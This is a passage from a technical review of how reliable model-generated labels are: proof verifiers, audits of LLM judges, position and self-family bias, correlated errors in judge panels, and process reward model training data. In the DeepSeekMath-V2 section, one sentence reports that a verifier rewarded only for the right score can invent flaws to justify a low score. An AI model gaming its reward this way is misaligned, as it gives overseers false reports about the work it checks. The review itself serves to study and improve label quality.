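The checkers may not have been experts. The only annotators the paper describes are four undergraduates, who labelled a related set of proofs. Two of them judged each proof, and a third settled disagreements. This is better than relying on one person, but the checkers may still have overturned some labels by mistake.

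The audit also covers only part of the training data. Roughly 13,400 of the 20,904 proofs came from groups in the published audit. Most of the rest are reference solutions that count as correct by default, students' work marked by two olympiad coaches, and deliberately empty or evasive answers that are easy to reject.

#### Verifiers that beat their teachers, on one test

Yang, Wang and colleagues trained verifiers of three sizes on these data and tested them on 238 proofs with human labels. The largest verifier was right 82.4% of the time, and the other two 79.0% and 76.8%. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote some of the training proofs but didn't label them, scored 69.6%. The results don't include DeepSeek-R1, which cast three of the five votes on every label.

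The students could outperform these teachers because they were trained on labels that were more accurate than a teacher's typical verdict. A single verdict from GPT-5-mini was correct about three quarters of the time on the test, while people upheld about 94% of the unanimous labels in the accepted groups. The unanimity rule and the audit had removed many of the teachers' mistakes before training.

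The test proofs came from the same sources, methods and models as the training proofs, which favoured the students. On the test set of *The Open Proof Corpus*, whose proofs came from elsewhere, the largest verifier scored 81.3%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 (80.9%) and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash (82.7%). The students seem to match their teachers in general and outperform them on proofs like those they were trained on.

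The smallest verifier is also worse at catching incorrect proofs than its overall accuracy of 76.8% suggests. It rejected only about 57% of the 97 incorrect test proofs, so it must have accepted about 90% of the correct ones to reach that accuracy. Training helped considerably, since the model it started from rejected about 44% of the incorrect proofs, but anyone using this verifier to screen proofs would still let through more than two in five incorrect ones.

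### Letting a confirmed flaw outweigh many clean verdicts

A unanimity rule lets any one judgment veto the others without determining which is right. This is wasteful for proofs, because one judge who spots a real gap should outweigh ten who miss it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) designed the labelling process in *DeepSeekMath-V2* around this idea.

They began with human labels. Mathematical experts gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The researchers trained a model, the verifier, to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score. A verifier that earns rewards only for the right score can invent flaws to justify a low one. So experts also graded a set of analyses, and the researchers used the grades to train a second model that checks whether a reported flaw is real.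 The two models label a new proof as follows:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the checking model makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the flaw.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives checking, the proof gets 1.
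5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

An invented example shows how the numbers interact. Suppose the verifier writes 16 analyses and two valid ones are enough to fail a proof. One proof has a subtle gap, and each analysis has a 20% chance of reporting it and surviving the check. Another proof is correct, and each analysis has a 1% chance of reporting a false flaw that survives. If the analyses are independent and all reports of a flaw give the same score, the outcomes are:

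| | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with a subtle gap | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Correct proof | 1% | 14% | 85% |

A majority vote among the same 16 analyses would catch the gap less than 0.2% of the time. But if a single valid analysis were enough to fail a proof, the process would label about 15% of correct proofs as flawed. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends heavily on k and on the quality of the checking model. Neither helps if the verifier never detects the gap, because the proof then gets a 1 regardless of the number of analyses.

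Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is plausible. A person who reads "step 4 assumes that the function is continuous" knows where to look. Sending only the disputed proofs to experts also makes sense, because the models have narrowed down what the experts need to settle.

In the last two rounds of training, however, this process replaced human annotation entirely. The researchers presumably discarded the disputed proofs from then on. The only evidence that the labels were still good is one sentence reporting that quality checks found they "aligned well with expert judgments". The paper doesn't report how many labels the experts checked, how often they agreed, or what values n, m and k had, so other researchers can copy the method without knowing how accurate its labels were.

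The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 when the researchers added the checking model to training. The checking model itself assigned those scores, though, so the increase mostly shows that the verifier learned to produce analyses that the checking model rates highly.

The second result is more persuasive. Experts graded the system's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and found 20 of the problems completely solved, all with proofs that had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. For the unsolved problems, the model had typically identified real flaws in its own attempts. This suggests that passing all 64 checks is evidence that a proof is correct. But these proofs were selected through a long search for the best answer, while the training labels covered proofs that were much more ordinary.

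### What makes an audit informative

The four audits differ in almost every respect that affects how much weight they can bear:

| Audit | Labels checked | Who checked them | Were discarded items checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 400 pairs | Three experts and three models | No |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | 657 unanimous labels in 30 groups | People, apparently undergraduates | Apparently yes, people also judged proofs on which the models split |
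| Shao and colleagues | Not stated | Experts | Not stated |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 yes-or-no labels | One author | No filter, so nothing to check |

None of the four papers states whether the checkers were blinded to the model's label until they had decided. The experts who checked the reasoning traces labelled them independently, which suggests they were blinded but doesn't confirm it. Blinding matters because people may defer to a verdict that sounds reasonable. Some of the experts may have done this when Hwang and colleagues showed them a model's reasons.

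*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, used an unblinded audit. Experts saw a claim, the judge's evidence and the judge's verdict, then said whether they agreed. They agreed 88–94% of the time for the two most important kinds of verdict. This method measures whether a verdict is defensible, but an expert starting from scratch might have chosen a different one or found evidence that the judge had missed.

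*CausalVerify* (2026) checked its labels more carefully. Four models had labelled published studies by method and direction of effect. A human annotator then labelled 30 of the papers from the original documents, without seeing the models' votes or the consensus. *CausalVerify* reports agreement separately for strong and weak consensus, so readers can see whether a larger majority among the models deserves more trust. With only one annotator, the audit can't separate the models' mistakes from the annotator's, and *CausalVerify* warns that its labels remain substantially ambiguous.

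A model judge's agreement with experts is easier to interpret alongside the experts' agreement with one another. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the report. Two of them gave the same label to only 48% of the claims (kappa 0.22). The best model judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Readers who saw only the judge's agreement with the experts might have concluded that the judge was broken, but the task was hard for the experts too.

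#### How many labels, and which ones

For a simple random sample of n labels, the usual 95% margin of error on an agreement rate p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 400 labels, 6 for 100 and 13 for 22. Even a perfect score is weak evidence when the sample is small. The checkers upheld all 17 unanimous labels in one ProofVerifier group, but the error rate could still be as high as 16%.

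Checking a larger share of the doubtful labels than a random sample would include is often worthwhile. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) audited 318 of 1,220 model-labelled records, deliberately including all 35 with a low-confidence label. Two people checked the records independently and then agreed on a final answer. They removed about 4% of the model's labels, but more often they found that the model had left out a label, an error that checking only the existing labels would not reveal.

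An audit that oversamples doubtful labels has to weight its results by each group's share of the dataset. Suppose 9,000 labels are confident and 95% right, and 1,000 are doubtful and 70% right. Checking 200 of each kind would give a raw accuracy of 82.5%, but the accuracy for the whole dataset is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

Researchers can also use this approach on the items a filter discards. Checking a small sample would show whether the filter is removing bad labels or just hard cases, and how well the judge would perform on unfiltered text. Of the four audits in the table, only the one by Yang, Wang and colleagues comes close to doing this. They include proofs with split verdicts in their test set, which makes the test more realistic than filtered data would, but they don't report the results for those proofs separately.

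#### Who decides what counts as an error

For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, one author checked 420 items and disagreed with the automatic label on 42. In one experiment, the label differed on 35 of 220 items, and the paper attributes all 35 to errors in reading the model's output, not to bad labels. That may well be right, but it favors the checker's own benchmark, so ideally an outsider would settle the disputed items too. *MIRROR* also had five raters label 600 items without seeing the automatic labels, and they were unanimous on 85.5%.

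#### When an audit goes out of date

An audit applies to the kind of text the checkers sampled, and that text changes as models improve. Shao and colleagues point out that a better proof writer may make errors that the current verifier misses. A sample from an early round of training would therefore be weak evidence of label accuracy in a later one.

Zhou and colleagues' distilled model was less reliable on a variant of the search agent it was developed on. On questions from one dataset, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88% of excerpts from the original agent but only 73% from the variant, and kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.38. The variant often went straight from retrieving documents to its next search. Claude judged that it had used the documents in 24% of cases, compared with 34% for the distilled model. The 100 hand-made labels all came from the original agent's output, so they could not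 have revealed the drop in agreement.

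## What tests of order swaps and judge panels show

An audit checks the labels that a filter lets through, while other experiments test the filter itself. They give a judge the same texts in both orders, or give several judges the same items, and count the mistakes that disappear. Most used summaries, code, chat answers or short questions, and only a few used long reasoning.

### How often verdicts reverse

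In *BayesJudge*, three small models compared pairs of news summaries in both orders. The table covers the pairs whose verdict changed with the order.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | Chose the first text both times | Chose the second text both times | Other inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

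The main experiments used 1,000 pairs, but these counts are reported without a total. If they are also out of 1,000 pairs, a swap filter would discard 14% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 91% of Claude's.

*BayesJudge* also estimates how strongly each judge favors one position by comparing its verdicts on the same two texts in both orders. Swapping the texts reverses the effect of position but not the effect of quality. When two summaries are equally good and the judge doesn't call a tie, Claude Haiku 4.5 picks the second one an estimated 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 56%. The last figure is compatible with no bias.

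Some older open models instead favour the text shown first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compare answers to 194 chat prompts. The judges reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and Gemma did so on 78.8%. Indecision alone can't explain these rates, because a judge that decided afresh each time would reverse on at most half of the pairs. The judges chose the first text in 77.8% of comparisons, which implies that nearly every reversal favoured the text shown first. A fixed correction for one direction would therefore make some judges worse, but asking in both orders works whichever position a judge favours.

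Reversals may be rarer on long reasoning, at least with a capable judge. When Zhang, Li and colleagues labelled reasoning traces with DeepSeek-V3.2, their swap and repetition filters together removed only about a fifth of the pairs.

### Filtering single criteria

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) discards only the unreliable parts of a judgment, whereas a swap filter normally discards the whole pair. Its judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, lists criteria for a programming task and compares two programs on each one. It then repeats the comparisons with the programs in the opposite order and drops every criterion on which its verdict changed. A final prompt uses the remaining verdicts to pick the winning program.

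Before filtering, the first program won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and the second won 31.5%, a gap of 12.9 points. After filtering, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%, a gap of only 1.7 points.

The paper's text reports 25,464 discarded verdicts, or about 34%. However, its counts fall from 75,177 verdicts before filtering to 55,511 after, a drop of 19,666, or 26%, so the two figures can't describe the same set of verdicts.

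If the counts are right, the filter removed about 11,000 verdicts for the first program, 8,300 ties and only about 400 verdicts for the second program. This pattern is expected if the judge favors the first position, because a verdict for the second program already goes against that bias and swapping the order would rarely overturn it.

Filtering out position bias raised the system's agreement with human preferences only slightly, from 63.6% to 64.6% on 3,785 comparisons, so most of the judge's disagreements with people evidently had little to do with order. Written guidance about what people tend to value, which a model had distilled from training examples, added 3.1 points in the same system.

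*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. It lists twelve biases, including position bias and a tendency to read the second answer as a correction of the first. Most of the others, such as a preference for confident wording, citations or attractive formatting, persist when the answers are swapped, as a preference for length does. The paper distinguishes these biases from errors, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to tell which answer is better. A swap exposes such an error only if the judge changes its choice when the order changes.

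### Majority and unanimity on proofs

The most relevant test of panels is Grayzel (2026), *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, in which three inexpensive open models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. Each model saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and gave 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A 6 or 7 counted as a pass, and the experts had passed 341 proofs by that standard.

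A proof passes under the majority rule if at least two of the three models pass it, and under the unanimity rule only if all three do. Both rules label every proof, whereas a consensus filter would drop those with split votes. In the table, precision is the share of proofs passed by a judge that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the experts that the judge also passed.

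| | Agreement with experts | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation with expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 64.0% | 95.3% | 0.74 |
| Majority | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% | 0.77 |
| Unanimity | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% | 0.73 |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority removed 62 of 107 undeserved passes, but also 46 deserved ones. Unanimity is therefore better suited to collecting correct proofs for training than to choosing which proofs an expert should read. The majority rule, using the middle of the three grades, was also better at ranking proofs by quality.

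The unanimity rule gave the steadiest results. Over four runs on 200 of the proofs, its agreement with the experts averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The majority rule averaged 87.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Used alone, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS varied by more than two points, while Gemma was slightly steadier than the majority rule.

Much of the benefit of unanimity seems to come from making lenient judges stricter. With GPT-OSS as the only judge, requiring all three of its runs to pass a proof raised agreement from 85.1% to 88.8%, while a majority vote of the same runs reached 84.7%, no better than a single run. Strictness helps when about two thirds of the proofs should fail, but it would help less in a set of mostly correct proofs.

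On the 600 proofs not used to choose the models or rules, unanimity and majority rule both had 87.3% agreement, although Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would have the highest. Unanimity again traded recall for precision on these proofs and on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 graded proofs. On ProofBench, it raised precision from 79% to 89% but rejected 39 of the 94 proofs that the experts had passed, while the majority rule rejected 17. A unanimous panel is at least as strict as its strictest member, which here was DeepSeek.

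The best single model changed from one set of proofs to the next. GPT-OSS led in the first run on the 200 proofs, DeepSeek on the full 1,000 and Gemma on ProofBench. The majority rule's kappa was never more than 0.05 below the leader's, and on ProofBench it was higher. This is a good reason to use a panel even if it rarely beats its best member, since evaluators may not know in advance which model will be best.

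#### What a consensus filter would have kept

Grayzel doesn't report results for a filter that drops split votes, but the published figures are enough to calculate them. The three models agreed on 767 of the 1,000 proofs, and 92.6% of those shared labels matched the experts' verdicts. On the 233 split votes, the majority was right only 66% of the time. The filter would therefore have separated good labels from doubtful ones fairly well.

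The panel would have worked much better if the models' errors had been independent. Three judges with these accuracies would then agree on about 59% of proofs and be right on more than 99% of those. All three would be wrong on about four proofs in 1,000, but they were actually all wrong on 57. Unanimous fails matched the experts' verdicts 97% of the time, compared with 85% for unanimous passes.

Not all of these 57 are serious mistakes. Of the 45 undeserved unanimous passes, 32 went to proofs that an expert had graded 4 or 5, which are grades the models could not give. The models had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 counts as a pass. Only 13 of the 310 unanimous passes went to proofs that an expert had given 3 points or fewer.

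The expert grades may also contain errors. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, graded 40 proofs on which the unanimity rule and the expert disagreed, without seeing either verdict. Its grade matched the expert's on 22 and the panel's on 18. This is weak evidence about which was right, because GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the panel, but it suggests that many of these cases were close.

### How many votes a panel is worth

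One can express shared error as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If the judges' errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and each judge counts as a full vote. If the judges always err on the same items, φ is 1 and the whole panel counts as one vote.

The nine models in Kohli's test on sentence pairs came from seven families, but their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Five judges gave almost two effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.39 = 2.6. Human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three datasets.

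*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, found much the same result with a larger panel. Grayzel's counts show how often each pair of models erred together, so the three proof graders can be added to the comparison.

| Panel | Task | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Relations between short texts, three datasets | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
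| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Three models (calculated from Grayzel) | Olympiad proofs | 0.43 | 1.6 |

Judges therefore share errors on longer texts as well as short ones. The figures are only roughly comparable, though, and they probably overstate how often judges make the same mistake, because several good judges will seem to err together whenever the reference label is wrong or arbitrary. Labels can be arbitrary in Kohli's datasets because people often disagree about the items, and on the proofs because the grading scale is coarse.

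*SynthAVE* also shows that adding a model from another developer improves a panel more than adding a second prompt for the same model. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula, even an unlimited panel from one family would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent votes, compared with 2.9 if every judge came from a different family.

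Judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. Replacing every judge with a more accurate one should reduce the number of mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to detect by comparing votes.

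Shared errors can also make a panel worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, beat all its members. Equal votes probably work best when the members are about equally good, because several weaker models that agree can outvote a much better one.

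### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also prefer text from its own model family, and asking in both orders doesn't remove this preference. Awuni and colleagues measured it after combining the verdicts from the two orders and counting a reversal as a tie.

Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the study, so a Qwen judge that often prefers them may be right rather than biased. To separate bias from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have inflated the estimate to 16.0 points. For Yi, which wrote the weakest answers, this second method shows no bias, while comparing judges again gives 7.6 points.

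All four families favoured their own responses, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and 6.7 on average. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human preferences on a subset of the pairs. Discarding pairs whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped would probably make this preference more prominent. The 6.7 points come from only the 44.6% of pairs on which the verdict held, so the preference among those pairs would be about 15 points if reversals were spread evenly. That estimate is rough because the reversals were not spread evenly.

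Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is more familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to a judge, word by word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

Other studies disagree about how generally judges favour their own answers or those of their model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, weaker Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports differences between −38% and +90% across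 judges on one benchmark. Measuring the preference for each judge and task seems wiser than assuming a typical value.

There is less evidence of family preference in judging proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed fewer proofs than the experts did, whichever model had written them. The gap was 2.8 points for proofs by its relative DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. This suggests family preference, but Grayzel notes that the sample is too small to confirm it. *The Open Proof Corpus* offers some support, since most of the models there were less accurate at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs.

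### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of an error that survives both kinds of filter. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Five models then judged pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer, and had to pick the correct one. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. Its verdict was the majority of five attempts.

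The researchers also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself. The table gives kappa with the experts for three of the judges.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
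| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer, even with both orders and five votes, presumably because they misunderstood the question in the same way each time. They did even worse on these questions when they wrote their own solutions first, because they then compared the answers with a wrong solution.

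Giving the judges a correct reference answer restored most of the agreement with experts that they had lost on questions they answered incorrectly themselves. On the questions each had failed, the small Qwen model with an expert reference agreed with the experts far more than GPT-4o did without one. The reference also reduced the judges' tendency to accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

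A model may be able to write the references instead of experts, but someone has to check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given expert references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked. Of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Kappa was 0.21 with deliberately wrong references and 0.46 with no reference.

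These judges are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the test directly with current ones. The newer evidence is indirect. On the olympiad proofs with planted errors, the best agreement with experts fell when the models had no reference solution or marking scheme, so references still appear to help. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges without references were about 10% less accurate than frontier models, but found no such gap when supplying references.

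Current models can answer many more hard questions than GPT-4o could, so fewer questions should fall into the "No" rows of the table. It is unknown whether they judge any better on the questions they still can't answer. For long-form reasoning, these probably include research-level proofs and specialist reports for which nobody has a reference solution to give them.

| Filter | Errors it removed | Errors that survived | Texts in the tests |
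|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap on whole pairs | Verdicts that followed position | Preference for the judge's own family, and misjudged questions that the judge couldn't answer | Summaries, chat answers, finance and mathematics answers |
| Order swap on single criteria | Nearly all of the lean toward the first text | Most disagreements with human preferences | Code |
| Majority of one model's votes | Little, in the one direct comparison with a single run | Misjudged questions that the judge couldn't answer | Olympiad proofs, finance and mathematics answers |
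| Unanimity among three models | More than half of the majority rule's undeserved passes | Undeserved passes that all three models gave | Olympiad proofs |

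## Training experiments that compare human and model labels

Besides filtering and auditing labels, researchers can train the same kind of model on different labels and compare how well the resulting models perform. In the best-known such experiment, models trained on human labels did best on one test and worst on another.

### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained process reward models on three kinds of step labels, each time starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The human labels came from PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has about 800,000 usable labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The second kind came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step of 860,000 solutions. The third came from Monte Carlo estimation on the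 same solutions.

Monte Carlo estimation, as described earlier, marks a step wrong only if all eight of a model's attempts to continue from it miss the known answer. Suppose a problem asks for 15% of 80, plus 10, so the answer is 22. A solution correctly takes 10% of 80 as 8, wrongly takes 5% of 80 as 5, and adds 8, 5 and 10 to get 23. The attempts from each step might turn out as follows:

| Continuing after | Attempts that reach 22 | Label |
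|---|---|---|
| 10% of 80 is 8 | 8 of 8 | Correct |
| 5% of 80 is 5 | 1 of 8 | Correct |
| 8 + 5 + 10 = 23 | 0 of 8 | Wrong |

One attempt corrected the error, so the incorrect step is labeled correct. The third step is labeled incorrect instead, even though its addition is right.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls such labels false positives. False negatives, which are correct steps marked wrong, are common on hard problems. If a model has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer from a correct step, all eight attempts fail 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If the chance is 5%, they all fail 66% of the time. Requiring more than one success would mislabel even more correct steps, which may be why Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got worse results with every stricter threshold they tried.

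They tested the reward models in two ways. ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions with human step labels, measures whether a model can find the first wrong step. Its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. In the other test, a language model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. Only the final answer counted. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and needs no reward model, served as the baseline.

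| Training labels | Samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| None (majority voting) | – | – | 66.2% |

ProcessBench results differ greatly between easy and hard problems, which the averages don't show. The next table compares results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

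| Training labels | GSM8K: errors found | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |
| Model judge | 44% | 99% | 22% | 95% |
| Monte Carlo | 62% | 91% | 12% | 54% |

On the easy problems, the Monte Carlo model found the most errors, but on the hard ones it found the fewest and rejected almost half of the correct solutions. One would expect this from labels that depend on whether another model can finish the problem. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues similarly say that such a reward model partly learns to predict future success, when it should assess the current step.

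### Why the order reversed

The best-of-eight test counts a right answer as a success even if the argument is bad. Suppose six of the eight solutions reach the right answer through a flawed step, and the other two reach a wrong answer through errors that are harder to detect. A reward model that detects only the six flawed steps will pick one of the wrong answers, while one that detects no errors will probably pick a right answer.

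Zhang, Zheng and colleagues support this explanation with 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The model trained on human labels found the first error in about a third of them, while a model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older Monte Carlo dataset, found it in about 4%. Four published reward models gave their lowest step score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of responses, so they seem to grade answers more than steps.

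The explanation is probably right but incomplete, because ignoring flawed steps isn't enough for a high best-of-eight score. The Math-Shepherd model ignored nearly all of them and scored 64.3%, below the model trained on human labels. The reward model that the Qwen team eventually released improved on both tests, so the two don't have to conflict.

The reversal is also small. On best-of-eight, the models trained on human and Monte Carlo labels differ by one percentage point, and about 0.7 points of that come from Minerva Math, one of seven benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on human labels scored slightly higher. The differences on ProcessBench are 10 points or more, so they deserve much more weight.

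### Different labels on different solutions

The comparison between the judge and Monte Carlo estimation is fairly well controlled, because both labelled the same solutions and the student model was the same. The comparison with human labels is not well controlled, because PRM800K covers different problems, all from the MATH competition dataset, and its solutions come from a different model.

Even the sample counts are hard to compare. PRM800K has about 102,000 solutions before any filtering, so the 264,000 samples can't all be separate solutions. Most of its labels belong to solutions that reach a wrong answer, because OpenAI mainly showed its labellers those, so a reward model that uses PRM800K is trained on many errors. The judge-trained model accepted nearly every correct solution but missed most errors. The judge may have been too lenient, or its 860,000 solutions may have contained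 fewer errors to learn from.

Some evidence suggests that the solutions matter apart from their labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a reward model on PRM800K's solutions without the labels. That model scored 8 to 14 F1 points higher than a prompted model judge on each part of ProcessBench. A better experiment would have had the judge relabel PRM800K, so that only the labels changed.

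The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also weak by current standards. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested it directly on ProcessBench, it scored 61.2. The small student model trained on its labels scored almost 15 points lower, and even the one trained on human labels scored lower than the judge.

### What the consensus filter added

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then trained a model on the roughly 40% of solutions that passed their consensus filter, which kept those where the judge and Monte Carlo estimation put the first error in the same place. This model did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

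Matching the results of the judge-labelled set with 40% of the data reduces training compute but not the amount of labelling, because both methods have to label every solution before their labels can be compared. At this scale, there is also no sign that training on the labels kept after the comparison produced a more accurate model than training on the judge's labels alone.

The filter looks better in a larger experiment. The team had trained a reward model on Monte Carlo labels for about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions each. It scored 40.2, practically the same as the 40.1 from the smaller set, so more Monte Carlo labels didn't help. Filtering three million samples made this way left 1.5 million. The team trained the released 7B reward model on filtered data of this kind, and it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-eight.

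This is also well above the judge's own 61.2, just as the verifiers trained for *ProofVerifier* outperformed their teacher on one test. But the paper doesn't report a model trained on the judge's labels alone at the larger scale, so most of the improvement over plain Monte Carlo labels may come from the judge.

Agreement is probably more reliable for some solutions than for others. When a solution contains an error, two methods with unrelated weaknesses will rarely both identify the same wrong step as its location. But if a flawed solution reaches the right answer, the model that continues it will often reach that answer too, so Monte Carlo estimation finds no error. A lenient judge may also miss the flaw. The filter would then keep the solution labeled as correct, although such solutions are the most important ones for training a process reward model.

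### Newer judges

An experiment with a stronger judge reversed the main result. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used QwQ-32B as the judge, a model that reasons at length before answering and itself scores 81.6 on ProcessBench. The researchers also trained their own model on the human-labelled PRM800K, so the comparison between human and model labels comes from a single laboratory.

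| Labeller | Labeller's own F1 | Labelled solutions | Trained model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K, trained by Duan and colleagues) | – | – | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | 100,000 | about 67 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | 563,000 more, chosen from over a million | 75.0 |

With about 100,000 solutions, the model trained on the newer judge's labels already scored about 11 points higher than the one trained on human labels. The problems still differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to better labels. But the same objection applies to the earlier result in favor of human labels, which now looks like an advantage over one particular judge from 2024. Before Duan and colleagues added more data, the models trained on each judge's labels scored about 14 points below that judge, which suggests that much of a better judge's advantage carries over to the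 models trained on its labels.

Their method also reduces the number of labels needed. The reward model has several output heads that score each step separately, and the judge labels a solution only if the heads disagree noticeably or their average score is uncertain. This selection used half as many labels as labelling all 100,000 solutions and matched the result. In a later test, it beat a random selection of the same size.

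Such a rule favours difficult solutions, whereas a consensus filter tends to discard them. One could combine the two by using the student's uncertainty to choose solutions whose labels would be informative, then using disagreement between labellers to find which of those labels might be wrong.

#### Monte Carlo labels without a stronger judge

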